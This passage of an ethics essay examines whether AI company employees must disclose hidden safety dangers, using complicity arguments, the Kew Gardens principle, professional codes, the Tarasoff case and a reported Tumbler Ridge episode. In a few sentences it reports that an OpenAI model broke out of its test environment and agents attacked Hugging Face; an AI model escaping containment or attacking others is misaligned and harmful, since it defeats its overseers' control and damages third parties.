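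The broader complaint also does little to support a duty to disclose, because everybody already knows that these companies build AI. If building it is wrong, an employee who announces her opposition gives the public an opinion that may be valuable, but she still contributes to the wrong for as long as she keeps building. Complicity in the whole enterprise is therefore mainly a reason to stop working on it, while complicity in something hidden is a reason to reveal it. It is also easier to show that a company is deceiving the public than that building AI is wrong. If a company assures the public that the danger is negligible while its own safety staff tell management they estimate it at 10 percent, it is misleading people whichever figure turns out to be closer.

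### "Someone worse would do it"

Companies that build AI despite admitting the danger often argue that a less careful rival would build it anyway. Bernard Williams discussed an argument of this kind in "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973). George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, can take a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. He opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a man who will pursue the research more zealously. Williams thought George had a reason to refuse that a comparison of outcomes leaves out, because people are specially responsible for what they themselves do.

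A weaker form of the reply is that someone else would do the same. On Kutz's principle this is no defence, because a person's accountability never depended on the difference he made. Lepora and Goodin give it some weight. They count a contribution as essential if the wrong could not have happened without it in any nearby possible world, and as potentially essential if the wrong depends on it only along some paths. A back-up assassin whose partner hits the target is potentially essential. If a rival would have released an equally dangerous model a month later, the researcher's contribution is smaller but still counts.

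"Someone worse would do it" is a stronger claim, because it says that the contributor reduces the danger. Suppose a reckless company working alone would have a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. A careful company enters the field, with an even chance of getting there first and a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. If the reckless company behaves as before, the total risk falls to 3.5 percent. But if competition makes it skip tests and its own risk rises to 9 percent, the total is half of 2 plus half of 9, or 5.5 percent, and the careful company has made the world more dangerous by joining. The argument is sound only if the newcomer doesn't make its rival rush. An employee is badly placed to judge this and has a strong motive to believe the flattering answer. Zarkesh eventually stopped believing this argument about Anthropic.

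Even if the reply succeeds, it justifies a company only while that company is more careful than its rival. A company that keeps a failed test from its own release committee has given up that advantage. So an employee who stays because her company is more careful has more reason than most to report lapses. If she worries that a scandal would send customers to the reckless rival, she has a good reason to go to a regulator with authority over both companies rather than to a newspaper. But the worry doesn't justify silence, because it would equally excuse the staff of every company that believes itself to be the careful one.

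### Safety work that helps and safety work that covers

The tester could object that her job is to make the release less dangerous, so she cannot be contributing to the wrong. Lepora and Goodin's longest example shows how work meant to reduce harm can also contribute to a wrong. In 1994 more than two million people fled Rwanda during and after the genocide of the Tutsi, and the army that had carried out the killing took control of the refugee camps. It used the civilians as a shield, a source of recruits and a way to attract aid. Relief organisations fed and treated the refugees, although they knew, or should have known, that the militias would divert supplies. The United Nations refugee agency asked for lists of people who needed food, and the militia leaders drew them up.

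Lepora and Goodin judged these organisations complicit in the abuse of the refugees, though none of them wanted it. They also thought complicity could be the right choice. In their view, medical help at the height of the cholera epidemic was justified despite the support it gave to the militias, but organisations ought to stay away when the harm would outweigh the help. They still considered the contribution wrong in itself, even when it is the only way to achieve a greater good. In *Complicity and torture*, a review of their book, Henry Shue (2017) found it persuasive that contributing to other people's wrongdoing can sometimes be right.

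The tester's work resembles the aid. It finds faults that the company can fix, but it also lets the company tell customers that specialists have examined the model. While the company acts on her results, the good plainly outweighs the reassurance. Once the company buries them, her work does almost nothing except reassure customers, and 0.2 begins to seem too low for her contribution. She can check which situation she is in by asking whether her results have ever delayed or changed a release.

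One nurse in the camps said that she closed her eyes and treated people. Lepora and Goodin saw this as connivance, which means tacitly allowing a wrong by not looking at it. A tester who files her results and deliberately avoids asking where they go is doing something similar. The relief organisations also mostly failed to express disapproval of the militias. Staying for good reasons may have been defensible, but those reasons did not explain why they said so little.

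### Whether leaving is enough

If an employee is complicit because of her own contribution, it seems she could end her complicity by resigning, even if she said nothing. Complicity would then be an argument for quitting, and a company could lose its most scrupulous staff without the public learning anything.

But leaving stops only future contributions. The researcher's model keeps answering questions after he has gone. *What is complicity?* gives the case of someone who helps plan a heist, then backs out and takes no part in the robbery, but is still a complicit contributor to it. American criminal law treats withdrawal in much the same way. Under the Model Penal Code, a template that the American Law Institute published in 1962, an accomplice who drops out before the crime escapes liability only if he also makes his help wholly ineffective, gives the police timely warning, or otherwise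 makes a proper effort to prevent the crime.

This rule suits the four employees fairly well. The report author can make his contribution ineffective by correcting the text before publication, and if the company publishes the corrected version, he doesn't need to call a newspaper. The researcher cannot take his model back, so he can only warn someone. The tester's past work did little to cause the danger, and she can end most of her remaining contribution by no longer testing. Whether the office manager resigns or stays makes almost no difference to the water supply.

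Speaking does not always end complicity either. An insider who warns a regulator and returns to her desk may go on improving the same model. Davis allowed for this. His condition is that her work will contribute to the wrong if she stays silent, and he added that it might contribute even if she speaks. Disclosure certainly ends her part in the concealment. It is also, like the driver's call for an ambulance, something she can reasonably do to put matters right. If the company carries on anyway, she still has to decide whether to keep working there.

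Davis restricted whistleblowing to current insiders, so that, in CIO Wiki's summary, nobody can blow the whistle on a firm after leaving it. This is harmless as a definition, but as a limit on the duty it would fit poorly with his own comparison, because a driver cannot shed his obligations by leaving the scene. Jacob Coxon and David Robinson, who spoke publicly as they resigned, at least did not treat resignation as a reason to stay silent.

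### The flatmate who read the same file

Suppose the tester's flatmate, a schoolteacher, sees the results on her laptop. He has never worked for the company, so under Davis's conditions he has no duty to disclose the results. Yet if he could prevent thousands of illnesses by writing to a regulator, it would be strange to say that he may do nothing.

Davis can accept this, because his conditions state when complicity creates a duty and need not cover every reason to speak. Like anyone, the flatmate has a duty to prevent serious harm when this takes only a modest sacrifice. The researcher has that duty too, and a stricter one because the model is partly his work. So complicity explains why the researcher may have to give up a career while the flatmate has to give up only an evening and the price of a stamp, but not why either has a duty to act.

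Silence can contribute to wrongdoing. If criminals commit another crime because they know a witness will not report them, her connivance has become complicity. A company that expects its employees to keep quiet may take risks that it would otherwise avoid, and then even the office manager's silence contributes a little. The flatmate's silence does not contribute in this way, because nobody at the company is counting on it.

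### Kline's objection

Kline's complaint that complicity cannot explain why the public protects whistleblowers also applies to admiration. People admire Jeff Morris because he tried to protect the Commonwealth Bank's customers, and they would think less of him if he had mainly wanted to avoid being complicit. A theory that bases the duty on the whistleblower's own involvement seems to give the wrong reason for admiring him.

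Davis's best answer is that the reason an employee must speak can differ from the reason a state should protect her. Courts protect witnesses to convict criminals, but a witness's duty not to lie doesn't depend on whether a conviction follows. The source of a duty also need not be the motive for fulfilling it. The driver has to stop because he hit the cyclist, but once he stops he ought to be thinking about her injuries.

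Complicity theory also accounts for praise better than Kline's objection suggests. Morris exposed advice his colleagues had given, so his own complicity was slight. He did far more than it required, which is a good reason to admire him. If the man who wrote the safety report confessed after a year of silence, people would welcome the information, but few would call him a hero.

Kline's argument about the law is stronger. California's SB 53 covers only safety staff, which includes the tester, who is among the least complicit of the four, but may leave out the researcher whose model is the danger. That limit is reasonable if the legislature wants to hear from the people most likely to know, though it would be odd if the aim were to help employees out of complicity.

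## The argument from unique knowledge

The complicity argument ranks the water-plant tester well below the researcher who trained the model, although she knows far more about the danger than he does. A different argument starts from her knowledge:

1. An insider knows of a serious danger.
2. The people at risk will not learn of it in time unless she tells them, or tells someone who can protect them.
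3. Anyone who alone can warn people of a serious danger must warn them.
4. So she must disclose it.

The argument applies whether or not the insider helped cause the danger, so it would apply equally to a cleaner who found the only printout of the test results. The duty is still pro tanto, so a large enough loss can outweigh it.

The second premise is the hardest to establish. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* made a similar claim in 2024. It says that AI companies hold information the public lacks about what their systems can do, how well their protective measures work and how likely various harms are. It adds that, without effective government oversight, current and former employees are "among the few people who can hold them accountable". This is weaker than the premise because it doesn't say that insiders are the only such people, and because it applies only while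 effective oversight is missing. The letter uses the claim to demand the freedom to speak. But if the claim is true, it also counts against silence, because a warning that few people can give is less likely to come from anyone else.

### The Kew Gardens principle

The best-known account of when people must prevent harm they did not cause is the Kew Gardens principle. It comes from *The Ethical Investor* (1972), which John Simon, Charles Powers and Jon Gunnemann wrote after a Yale seminar on whether universities should use their shares to influence companies. They named the principle after the part of New York where a man murdered Kitty Genovese in 1964. The *New York Times* reported that 38 people had witnessed the crime without reporting it. This was false, according to Crime + Investigation's *How the 1964 Kitty Genovese Murder Spotlighted the Bystander Effect*, but the principle depends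 only on the judgment that neighbours who behaved that way would have done wrong.

McFarland (2012), in *Responsibility*, a commentary on an engineering case, lists its four conditions:

- Need: something fundamental, such as a person's life or a basic right, is under threat.
- Proximity: the person knows about the threat, or has a role in which others expect her to find out about it.
- Capability: she can help without damage to herself and without neglecting important duties to others.
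- Last resort: no other source of help is available.

Peat (1973), an early reviewer, thought the principle was little more than a metaphor. In *The University Portfolio and Social Responsibility*, he complained that the book stopped analysing rigorously at this point. He reduced the principle to a rule that anyone who can do something about a social injury, when nobody else will, ought to do whatever he can, "no matter how futile the effort may appear". He also doubted that buying shares from another investor connects a university closely enough to what a company does. That is a good objection to the book's use of the principle, since a shareholder usually knows no more than a newspaper reader, but it is much weaker against an employee who has read the test log. Peat's version also demands more than the principle's conditions do, because someone whose effort would be futile is not capable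 of helping.

The tester's case easily meets the condition of need, since poisoned water could make thousands of people ill. Many company secrets don't meet it. An insider who knows that the next model will disappoint customers has unique knowledge, but nobody's life depends on it. Broken safety promises are harder to classify. Kokotajlo and Saunders said that OpenAI had released GPT-4 in India in breach of its internal procedures. It is doubtful whether that release endangered anyone, but the public relies on the same procedures when a company releases something more dangerous.

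On proximity, McFarland concludes that the engineers who best understand a technology have a special duty to protect the public from it. But some insiders know more than others. The researcher at the tester's company has only heard that a test went badly, so he should ask the tester what happened before he considers calling a newspaper.

Simply knowing about a need can't single out an insider. Rulli and Millum (2014), in *Rescuing the duty to rescue*, reject attempts to limit the duty to rescue to victims who are close by or identifiable. They point out that visitors to Calcutta can see the malnourished children in its streets, yet people usually regard giving them money as charity. Everybody who passes can see those children's need, but very few people can see the danger in the tester's log, so her silence is much more likely to mean that nobody acts.

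McFarland calls the capability condition "very conservative", because on a strict reading an employee who would lose her job has no duty. He thinks an engineer ought to risk her job for a chance of preventing a near-certain nuclear meltdown. Rulli and Millum describe a man who can save a child on a railway line only by pushing his expensive sports car in front of the train, and report that many people think he must. So it is better to weigh an insider's loss against the harm, as the multiplier k does, than to let any serious loss cancel the duty. Capability also depends on what an insider can pass on, so the tester, who can tell a regulator which log to request, is more capable than the researcher, who can only repeat a rumour.

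The principle's main addition to Singer's pond is the condition of last resort, and the night before the Challenger launch shows how it works. When Boisjoly's managers overruled his warning about the booster's seals, he went no further, later saying there was "no point in me doing anything any further". McFarland adds that Ben Powers, at NASA, was in the same position. The astronauts hadn't been told about the engineers' objections and had only hours to find out. McFarland thinks the two men could do nothing effective without violating what they saw as their obligations to their employers. If they were mistaken about those obligations, they had an excuse for their silence, but the astronauts still depended on them.

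A regulator with the power to stop a release can't ask for a file that it has never heard of. So even in a country with strong laws, the tester may be the last resort until she tells an official where to look.

### Facts, judgments and corroboration

The duty is strongest for facts that the company keeps from outsiders, such as test results, incidents and broken commitments. Two such facts are that the tester got 12 workable answers in 40 trials and that the report to the release committee left out results. An official can check both, so the tester doesn't need to be famous or especially persuasive.

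The same reasoning limits how much she has to reveal. The 2024 letter accepts that people who report risks should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. The public needs to know that the model gives workable instructions for sabotage, but publishing the instructions would be dangerous, and the people at risk don't need to know how the company trained the model.

The duty is much weaker for judgments that outsiders can form themselves. The eminent computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the 2024 letter, though none of them worked for the companies it addressed. An employee who concludes from public evidence that companies are building AI too fast deprives the public of very little by staying silent. People may still give her opinion extra attention because she works at one of those companies, which is a reason to voice it but hardly makes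 silence wrong.

Some insiders' judgments about risk rest on facts that outsiders don't have. Suppose two researchers each put the chance of a catastrophe at 20 percent. One held that view before she joined the company. The other arrived thinking 5 percent and changed his mind after reading internal test results. Her estimate adds little to what outsiders already know, but his is a sign that they might also change their minds if they saw the results. He may have a duty to disclose those results, or at least the fact that they exist. An insider can tell which position she is in by asking what a well-informed critic of the company would learn from her files.

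People can have a responsibility to act even when their knowledge isn't unique. The business ethicist Thomas Dunfee argued that companies with a unique ability to relieve a human catastrophe must use it. Ó Laoghaire (2022), in *Why (Some) Corporations Have Positive Duties to (Some of) the Global Poor*, objects that this doesn't explain why companies should be free of onerous duties to meet equally intense but more common needs that many of them could help with. Similarly, if a hundred experts could all see a danger in public data and none mentioned it, they couldn't excuse themselves by pointing out that the others had seen it too. The argument from unique knowledge explains why an insider may have to do something that her neighbours can't, but it doesn't change anyone else's duties.

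An insider can also corroborate what outsiders already suspect. Suppose a newspaper reports, from one anonymous source, that a company left failing results out of its safety report, and the company denies it. An official thinks the story has a 50 percent chance of being true, and will order an inspection only if she is at least 80 percent sure. An employee then confirms the story in confidence. If that confirmation is five times as likely when the story is true as when it is false, the odds rise from even to 5 to 1, or 83 percent, and she orders the inspection. A second confirmation of equal strength would raise the odds to 25 to 1, or 96 percent, but would not change her decision.

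Corroborating a claim can therefore be as much of a duty as revealing a new fact, but only while doubt about the claim is preventing action. The duty also depends on what the corroborator adds. Two colleagues who read the same file can each confirm that it exists, but neither can confirm that the tester ran the trials properly. One more frightened employee would have added little to the anonymous accounts in the November 2026 report on unreleased models, whereas someone who could direct an official to a measurement would have added a great deal.

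### When companies publish more themselves

By late 2026, outsiders could learn much more about AI companies than when the 2024 letter appeared. Developers published incident reports and risk assessments, outside evaluators had some access to unreleased models, and executives said publicly that the technology might be catastrophic. Each of these makes it more likely that a danger will become public without an insider's help.

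Let q be the chance that a company report or an evaluator would reveal a danger in time and as effectively as an insider would. A warning about the water plants then averts (1 − q) × 13 bad years instead of 13. The table again applies the proportional view with k = 10.

| Disclosure | Ten times the expected loss | q = 0 (13 averted) | q = 0.5 (6.5 averted) | q = 0.9 (1.3 averted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
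| Tester reports in confidence to a regulator | 1 | Required | Required | Required |
| Senior scientist reports under her own name | 10 | Required | Optional | Optional |
| Tester goes to the press | 50 | Optional | Optional | Optional |

Greater openness therefore weakens the duty, but first for disclosures that require a real sacrifice. If there is about a one in four chance that the truth will come out anyway, the senior scientist no longer has to report under her own name. The tester would still have to write her confidential letter unless that chance were above 92 percent. Few employees could be that confident that a result their own managers had left out would become public.

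Timing also matters, because an incident report appears after the incident. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an employee who foresaw that an OpenAI model might break out of its test environment, as happened before the Hugging Face attack, and told a government body. OpenAI and METR later published accounts of the attack, so repeating those details in September would have added nothing. In the spring, that employee might have been the only person willing to give the warning. If the *New York Times* report that Casar's group cited is right, the two employees who complained to executives about poor monitoring knew a hidden fact while it was still useful. But they may not have expected anything as serious as an attack on another company, and without a reason to expect serious harm, they would have had much less of a duty to go to a regulator.

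The companies also publish only limited information. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* found "systemic opacity in key areas" in June 2025, including safety practices and testing before release. The safety frameworks that SB 53 requires large developers to publish have probably narrowed some of those gaps. But a framework describes what a company intends to do, and the tester knows that her company did something else.

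A misleading report can strengthen the duty. Before the company publishes anything about water plants, a regulator might ask about them. Officials who have read a safety report that mentions no failed tests have less reason to ask, so q falls. Anyone who knows what the report omits then becomes harder to replace.

Outside evaluators change which facts only insiders know. An evaluator who ran similar trials might discover that the model helps saboteurs, but would be less likely to discover that managers had already seen such results and withheld them from the release committee. The assessors whom OpenAI admitted in November could not read its internal messages, so they could not see what staff had told their managers. An insider who can speak to an evaluator through an approved channel may be able to supply that information without going further, though SB 53 would not protect her.

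When executives voice the same fears as their staff, an employee who announces that AI could kill everyone is repeating what people have already heard. This was partly true even in 2024, when the signers of the letter supported their warning with OpenAI's own statement that "we are going to operate as if these risks are existential". Anyone could read there that OpenAI took the risks seriously, but the statement was also a promise about the company's conduct, and only insiders could see whether OpenAI kept it. As executives talk more openly about the danger, an insider has less need to speak about AI in general, and her knowledge of her own company's conduct becomes more valuable.

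### Knowledge nobody asked for

The tester took a job finding dangers, so she has little ground to complain if finding one gives her a duty to warn. Suppose instead that a payroll clerk at the company opens a misaddressed email containing the tester's results and an instruction to leave them out of the committee's report. The clerk could argue that special duties come from things people choose to do, such as making a promise or causing an accident. She only took a job paying the staff, and it seems unfair that an email sent to her by mistake should give her a new duty.

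But a passer-by doesn't ask to see a drowning child either. Seeing the child gives him an opportunity to fulfil a duty he already had, to prevent serious harm when he can do so without unreasonable sacrifice. The email gives the clerk the same kind of opportunity. Ó Laoghaire's account of dependence explains why this does not require her consent. He argues that one party depends strongly on another when the other is irreplaceable in meeting a core need, roughly one that people must meet to live decently. If you ask him for a lift to hospital, he has a much stronger obligation when you have a grievous head wound than when you want to surprise your husband, who is a nurse there. The difference comes from your need, since he volunteered for neither journey. He uses the idea to explain what companies owe the global poor, but it applies just as well to a clerk.

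Medicine offers closer examples, because doctors often learn of dangers they weren't looking for. Rulli and Millum note that clinicians must sometimes tell relatives or others about a patient's infectious disease or genetic risk when those people could do something about it. This duty can override confidentiality, and a doctor in the United States who fulfils it may face civil or criminal liability. They also discuss malaria researchers in Mali who find that a participant has a severe heart defect, which nobody in the country can treat. They think a researcher who is not wealthy would deserve praise for paying to fly her abroad for surgery but would not have to. But hardly anyone would doubt that the researchers should tell her about the defect. Disclosure by an AI insider is more like telling the patient than paying for the operation, because it gives people information they can use to protect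 themselves.

Doctors and engineers, however, accepted special duties when they entered their professions. The Engineering Council, which regulates British engineers, says that a concern may include something an engineer is not involved in but has "become aware of" at work. The clerk accepted no such duties, so these examples can't show that she must sacrifice as much as a doctor or an engineer.

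Her objection succeeds to that extent. McFarland thinks it unfair to require an engineer to make a large sacrifice to prevent a danger that the engineer did not intentionally cause, and it would be at least as unfair to require this of the clerk. Her multiplier, k, should therefore stay at 10. The calculation already accounts for the fact that the people at risk depend on her alone, because if nobody else is going to warn them, q is zero and her warning averts the full harm. Lowering k for the same reason would count that fact twice.

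With k at 10, the clerk would have to send a confidential letter if it carried as little risk for her as the tester's letter would for the tester. She doesn't need to understand the trials to give the regulator the date of the email and the names on it. Before writing, she could ask the tester, if it is safe, whether an official already has the results. If so, she can still report the instruction to leave the results out, which the tester may never have seen.

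## Duties that come with a job or profession

Unlike the payroll clerk, the water-plant tester agreed to look for dangers when her company hired her to find out what its models could do in the wrong hands. Under the complicity argument, she has to risk little, because her work did little to cause the danger. Under the argument from unique knowledge, her duty is much the same as the clerk's. If she has to risk more than either argument implies, it is probably because of her role.

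### Answering for an organisation's powers

The most ambitious argument from roles applies to anyone with a position in an organisation. In *Is Whistleblowing a Duty?*, Ceva and Bocchiola (2018) discuss Edward Snowden and Chelsea Manning, who leaked secret American government files. Ceva and Bocchiola argue that if whistleblowing is an individual act of dissent, it may be praiseworthy but is not a duty. They would instead treat it as an institutional duty, one of the ordinary ways an organisation accounts to the public for what it does.

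A tax inspector may open people's financial records to assess their tax, but not to settle a quarrel with a neighbour. Because she has this power for a specific purpose, she must be able to explain how she uses it. If a colleague misuses this power and the normal checks miss it, reporting him is part of her job, just as a bookkeeper has to point out that the accounts don't balance. Bocchiola and Ceva, in *Whistleblowing, or the resistance to institutional wrongdoing from within*, call this an "ethics of office", under which an institution's own members are primarily responsible for overseeing it. The inspector has this duty even if she took no part in the misuse and nobody is likely to be hurt.

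In *Whistleblowing and complicity in normative theorizing on political corruption*, Daniele Santoro objects to a related account of corruption by Ceva and Maria Paola Ferretti. He thinks that disclosure should be a last resort rather than a common practice, and that people in a hierarchy differ in their power to stop wrongdoing and so in their responsibility for it. His first point is right about newspapers but less so about an audit committee, which should hear from staff regularly. His second applies to the tester's company, where she can't make the release committee read her results. The head of safety, who promised to look into them, probably can, so he bears more responsibility.

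The theory is harder to extend to private companies. Snowden and Manning worked for a state, which holds its powers on the public's behalf. A company's staff answer to managers, then directors, and ultimately shareholders. A bakery, for example, doesn't owe the public an account of its recipes. The leading AI companies are a mixed case. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, American companies whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over that balance. But a company that asks for the public's trust because of its purpose has little ground to complain about an employee who reports that it has abandoned that purpose. Laws that make companies publish and follow a safety framework also give outsiders a standard to hold them to.

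A more serious limit is that the theory doesn't cover lawful conduct, because it applies only when someone uses a power against its purpose. At the tester's company, someone broke a rule by leaving her results out of the committee's report, so she has a duty to get them to the committee and then to the board. She has a duty to go further only if the company also owes outsiders an account of its testing, for instance because it published the rule. If the committee had instead read her results and lawfully decided to release the model anyway, nobody would have misused an office, however dangerous the decision. Jacob Coxon's complaint was largely about risks that the companies take openly, so the theory gives little support to the idea that colleagues who share his fears must say so.

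### What the engineering and computing codes require

Professions can impose duties that an employer's rules leave out. The code of ethics of the US National Society of Professional Engineers requires engineers to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". If someone overrules an engineer's judgment and this endangers life or property, the engineer must notify "their employer or client and such other authority as may be appropriate". The code also forbids engineers to reveal information without consent, except where the law or the code itself authorises or requires it, so the duty to notify takes priority over the duty of confidence.

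The society's ethics board applied this to an engineer who had agreed to keep his report on an occupied apartment building confidential. He found the structure sound, but his client told him that the electrical and mechanical systems broke safety rules. He warned the client and told nobody else. According to the NSPE, the board found that he acted unethically by not reporting the violations to the public authorities. His case is quite close to that of an AI insider bound by a secrecy agreement, because he learned of the danger in confidence and it lay outside his own speciality. But the board expected him to tell the authorities, which is a smaller step than telling the press.

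The current code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional society in computing, was adopted in 2018. It says that a computing professional "has an additional obligation to report any signs of system risks" if people could be hurt. This threshold is lower than the engineers', since nobody has to have overruled the professional first. If superiors hear the warning and do nothing, the code says only that "it may be necessary to 'blow the whistle'". It therefore requires reporting but leaves disclosure outside the organisation to the professional's judgment, and it cautions that misguided reports can themselves do harm.

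Neither code is enforceable against most AI researchers. The NSPE can discipline only its members. State boards that license engineers often have a similar rule about notifying authorities, but no state licenses AI researchers. The ACM addresses its code to everyone who works in computing, but its strongest penalty is expulsion, which doesn't affect researchers who never joined. It disciplined or expelled some people under its 1992 code. "It didn't happen a lot," Don Gotterbarn, who helped lead the revision, said in Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018). He said the association now preferred to talk with people about their decisions.

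A code can still have moral weight for people who never signed it. According to an article in Communications of the ACM, the association's magazine, the code should reflect "the conscience of the computing profession". If it does, it is evidence of what computing professionals owe the public, whether or not they belong to the association.

Michael Davis offered a different explanation, in which a professional code is an agreement among colleagues. An engineer who refuses to approve an unsafe design is better off if the employer can't find another who will, so each member gains when the others put safety first and owes them the same in return. This reason is weak for AI researchers at present. They have no shared code that their employers expect them to follow, so a researcher who refuses to go along with a bad decision can't count on colleagues to refuse too. The reason would be stronger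 if they adopted one.

### Staff who are paid for independent judgement

Some jobs carry a special responsibility because the work consists of judging what other people do. Bioethicists, for example, advise hospitals and drug companies on ethics. D. Robert MacDougall argues in *Whistleblowing and the Bioethicist’s Public Obligations* (2014) that they have a stronger duty to blow the whistle than other employees do. Earlier writers had argued that bioethicists have this stronger duty because ethics is their job. MacDougall rejects that reason because he doesn't think bioethicists have stricter moral obligations in general.

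MacDougall's own reason is that civil servants do not have divided loyalties. An ordinary employee faces a dilemma because she owes something to both the public and her employer, but a civil servant's employer is the public. He argues that bioethicists are like civil servants even when a company pays them, because they have no obligation to defer to the judgement of people with private interests.

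The comparison oversimplifies civil servants' position. A single public can have conflicting interests. For example, it may need to know about a surveillance programme but also need some of the details to stay secret. Snowden's critics and defenders both claimed to speak for the public.

MacDougall's argument also does less than it first seems to, because it only removes loyalty to the employer as a reason for silence. An insider who has good evidence and has tried the internal routes is already free to speak despite that loyalty. The loss she would suffer may still release her from a duty to speak, and his argument doesn't address how much loss she must accept.

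It still helps in working out which AI staff have to defer to their employer, and about what. A researcher who develops training methods is in much the same position as any other engineer. An evaluator at METR is close to MacDougall's bioethicist, because an outside assessment is worthless if the evaluator gives way to the company. The tester is somewhere in between. Her company may decide which tests she runs and whether to release the model, but not what she found. If her manager calls the results too noisy to include, she should listen to his reasons, but she doesn't have to agree. If the committee saw the results and released the model anyway, she would have done her job, and any duty to go further would have to come from the harm the model could cause.

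Reliance is a better reason to think the tester must risk more than the clerk. Swimmers on a guarded beach take less care because they trust the lifeguard. He took the job knowing this, so he has to go into rough water that another bather could stay out of. The release committee, customers and officials also take less care because they believe somebody has tested the model, and the tester accepted a salary to be that person.

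Suppose that this lowers her multiplier k from 10 to 5. Her warning would avert 13 bad years on average, so she must now accept up to 2.6 bad years herself, while the clerk must accept only up to 1.3. If reporting to a regulator under her own name would bring her two bad years, she has a duty to report. She still has no duty to go to the press, which would bring her five.

A stricter duty for safety staff might drive conscientious people into other jobs if they had to bear the whole burden alone. But lifeguards get training, a float and colleagues, and a company that wants people to trust its testers should give them comparable protection. The tester's duty also has a limit, just as a lifeguard need not swim out when he is sure to drown.

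### Therapists, teachers and diffuse danger

The law already requires people in some jobs to give warnings. The best-known example began in 1969, when Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar, but they let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her two months later.

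Her parents sued, and in 1974 the Supreme Court of California held that therapists had a duty to warn in such cases. It reheard the case and in 1976 replaced that duty with one to take reasonable care to protect the intended victim, which may mean warning her, telling the police or doing something else. "The protective privilege ends where the public peril begins," the court wrote. The duty came from the therapist's relationship with his patient. People generally have no legal duty to protect a stranger from somebody else.

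The same court declined in 1980 to extend this duty to vaguer threats. A county had released a young offender who had said he would kill a child in his neighbourhood but not which one, and within a day he killed a neighbour's son. The judges held that the county had no duty to warn the neighbourhood, partly because he had not threatened an identifiable person and a general warning would have done little good. California's legislature later wrote a similar limit into the law on therapists.

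Laws on reporting child abuse apply even when the reporter does not know that anyone is about to be hurt. In California, a teacher or doctor who reasonably suspects abuse must telephone the authorities as soon as possible and send a written report within 36 hours. Failing to report can bring up to six months in jail, but the law protects people who report from lawsuits and forbids their supervisors to stop them. When several colleagues know of the same case, they may choose one person to report it, but anyone who learns that this person failed to do so must report it.

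| Rule | What triggers the duty | Whom the person must tell | Does it cover the tester? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSPE code | Someone overrules an engineer and this endangers life or property | Employer or client, and any appropriate authority | Only by analogy, unless she is a member |
| ACM code | Signs of system risks that might cause harm | Leaders first, then perhaps outsiders | Yes in its wording, but nobody can enforce it unless she is a member |
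| California law on therapists | A patient's serious threat against an identifiable victim | The victim and the police | No |
| California law on child abuse | Reasonable suspicion that someone has abused or neglected a child | Police or child welfare officials | No |

The two laws work because the danger centres on a particular person. An official can visit a child whose name and address are known. The tester doesn't know who might use the model against a water plant, or which plant, and nobody has made a threat. If she warned everyone who drinks tap water, they could do little about it. The best recipient of a warning is a regulator who can delay the release.

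Some dangers from AI threaten a specific victim. Suppose an engineer at OpenAI had noticed test agents beginning to break into Hugging Face. The likely victim would have been a single company, whose security staff could have acted on a phone call. OpenAI would also have had more control over its agents than any therapist has over a patient. The reasoning in the Tarasoff case would apply quite well to that engineer, although the legal duty would not.

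### The Tumbler Ridge account

OpenAI faced a question closer to Tarasoff in June 2025, when its automated systems flagged a ChatGPT user who had written about gun violence over several days. heise online's *Rampage in Canada* reported that the company has acknowledged detecting the chats and deleting the account without telling the police. On 10 February 2026, the same person killed schoolchildren and members of their own family in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

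What happened inside the company is less certain, because the account rests on unnamed sources who spoke to *The Wall Street Journal*. They said that about a dozen employees had discussed whether to alert the Canadian police, and Fox News reported that some of them wanted to. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, management decided against it, but Fortune (2026) reported that the employees themselves made that decision. The difference matters morally. If managers overruled staff who feared for people's lives, those staff were in the position that the engineers' code describes, and an engineer following the code would have had to notify the authorities. If the group weighed the evidence and agreed, nobody was overruled, and they may simply have misjudged a hard case.

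According to The Decoder, a spokesperson said that the chats had not shown a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". That threshold is stricter in one way than the one in the 1976 ruling, which required the patient to pose a serious danger but not an imminent one. But if the chats named no intended victim, California law would probably not have obliged even a therapist to warn anyone.

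People who review chats also know much less about a user than a therapist knows about a patient. Some users who describe shootings are writing fiction. As an invented example, suppose a company flags 2,000 such accounts a year and four of the users go on to attack someone. If it reported all 2,000, the police would have to investigate 1,996 harmless people to find the four. A reviewer who has read several days of messages can do better than chance, so her judgement matters. But it is only fair to judge her by what the messages showed in June, before anybody knew about the attack.

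A reviewer who found the danger credible had at least a duty to press her case inside the company. If the messages pointed to a particular person or place, she would have had very strong reasons to call the police herself, since nobody outside the company knew and a call takes a few minutes, though she could have lost her job for it. If she had only a general sense that something was wrong, it is much less clear that she had to call.

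OpenAI has since changed the rule and said that its new policy would have sent the messages to the police (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages*, 26 February 2026). Sam Altman apologised to the town in April. Ceva and Bocchiola's emphasis on the institution seems right here. It was the company's job to set a sensible threshold before it needed one, rather than leave a dozen employees to work out for themselves when to report a customer.

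### When employers make reporting compulsory

A company could go further and order every employee to report any danger she learns of. In 2008, Tsahuridu and Vandekerckhove asked whether company whistleblowing policies let employees act on their conscience or are another way for management to control staff and make them liable for ethics at work. They later opposed a legal duty to blow the whistle.

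Making reports compulsory pushes a policy towards controlling employees. Suppose that the tester's company requires staff to report every safety concern within two days. The researcher who trained the model hears a rumour about a bad test but doesn't report it because he thinks it is too vague. After a saboteur poisons a water supply, the company dismisses the researcher for breaking the policy and announces that its procedures were sound. The rule was meant to protect the public, but it has mainly shifted blame from the managers who left out the results to the researcher.

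Requiring staff to report also takes the decision away from the person who knows the facts. As under a legal duty, staff who fear punishment will report things they don't believe are dangerous. Such policies usually require a report inside the company, so an employee may feel that she has done her duty once she has filled in the form. The tester told her manager, the head of safety and the board's safety committee, and the model was still on course for release.

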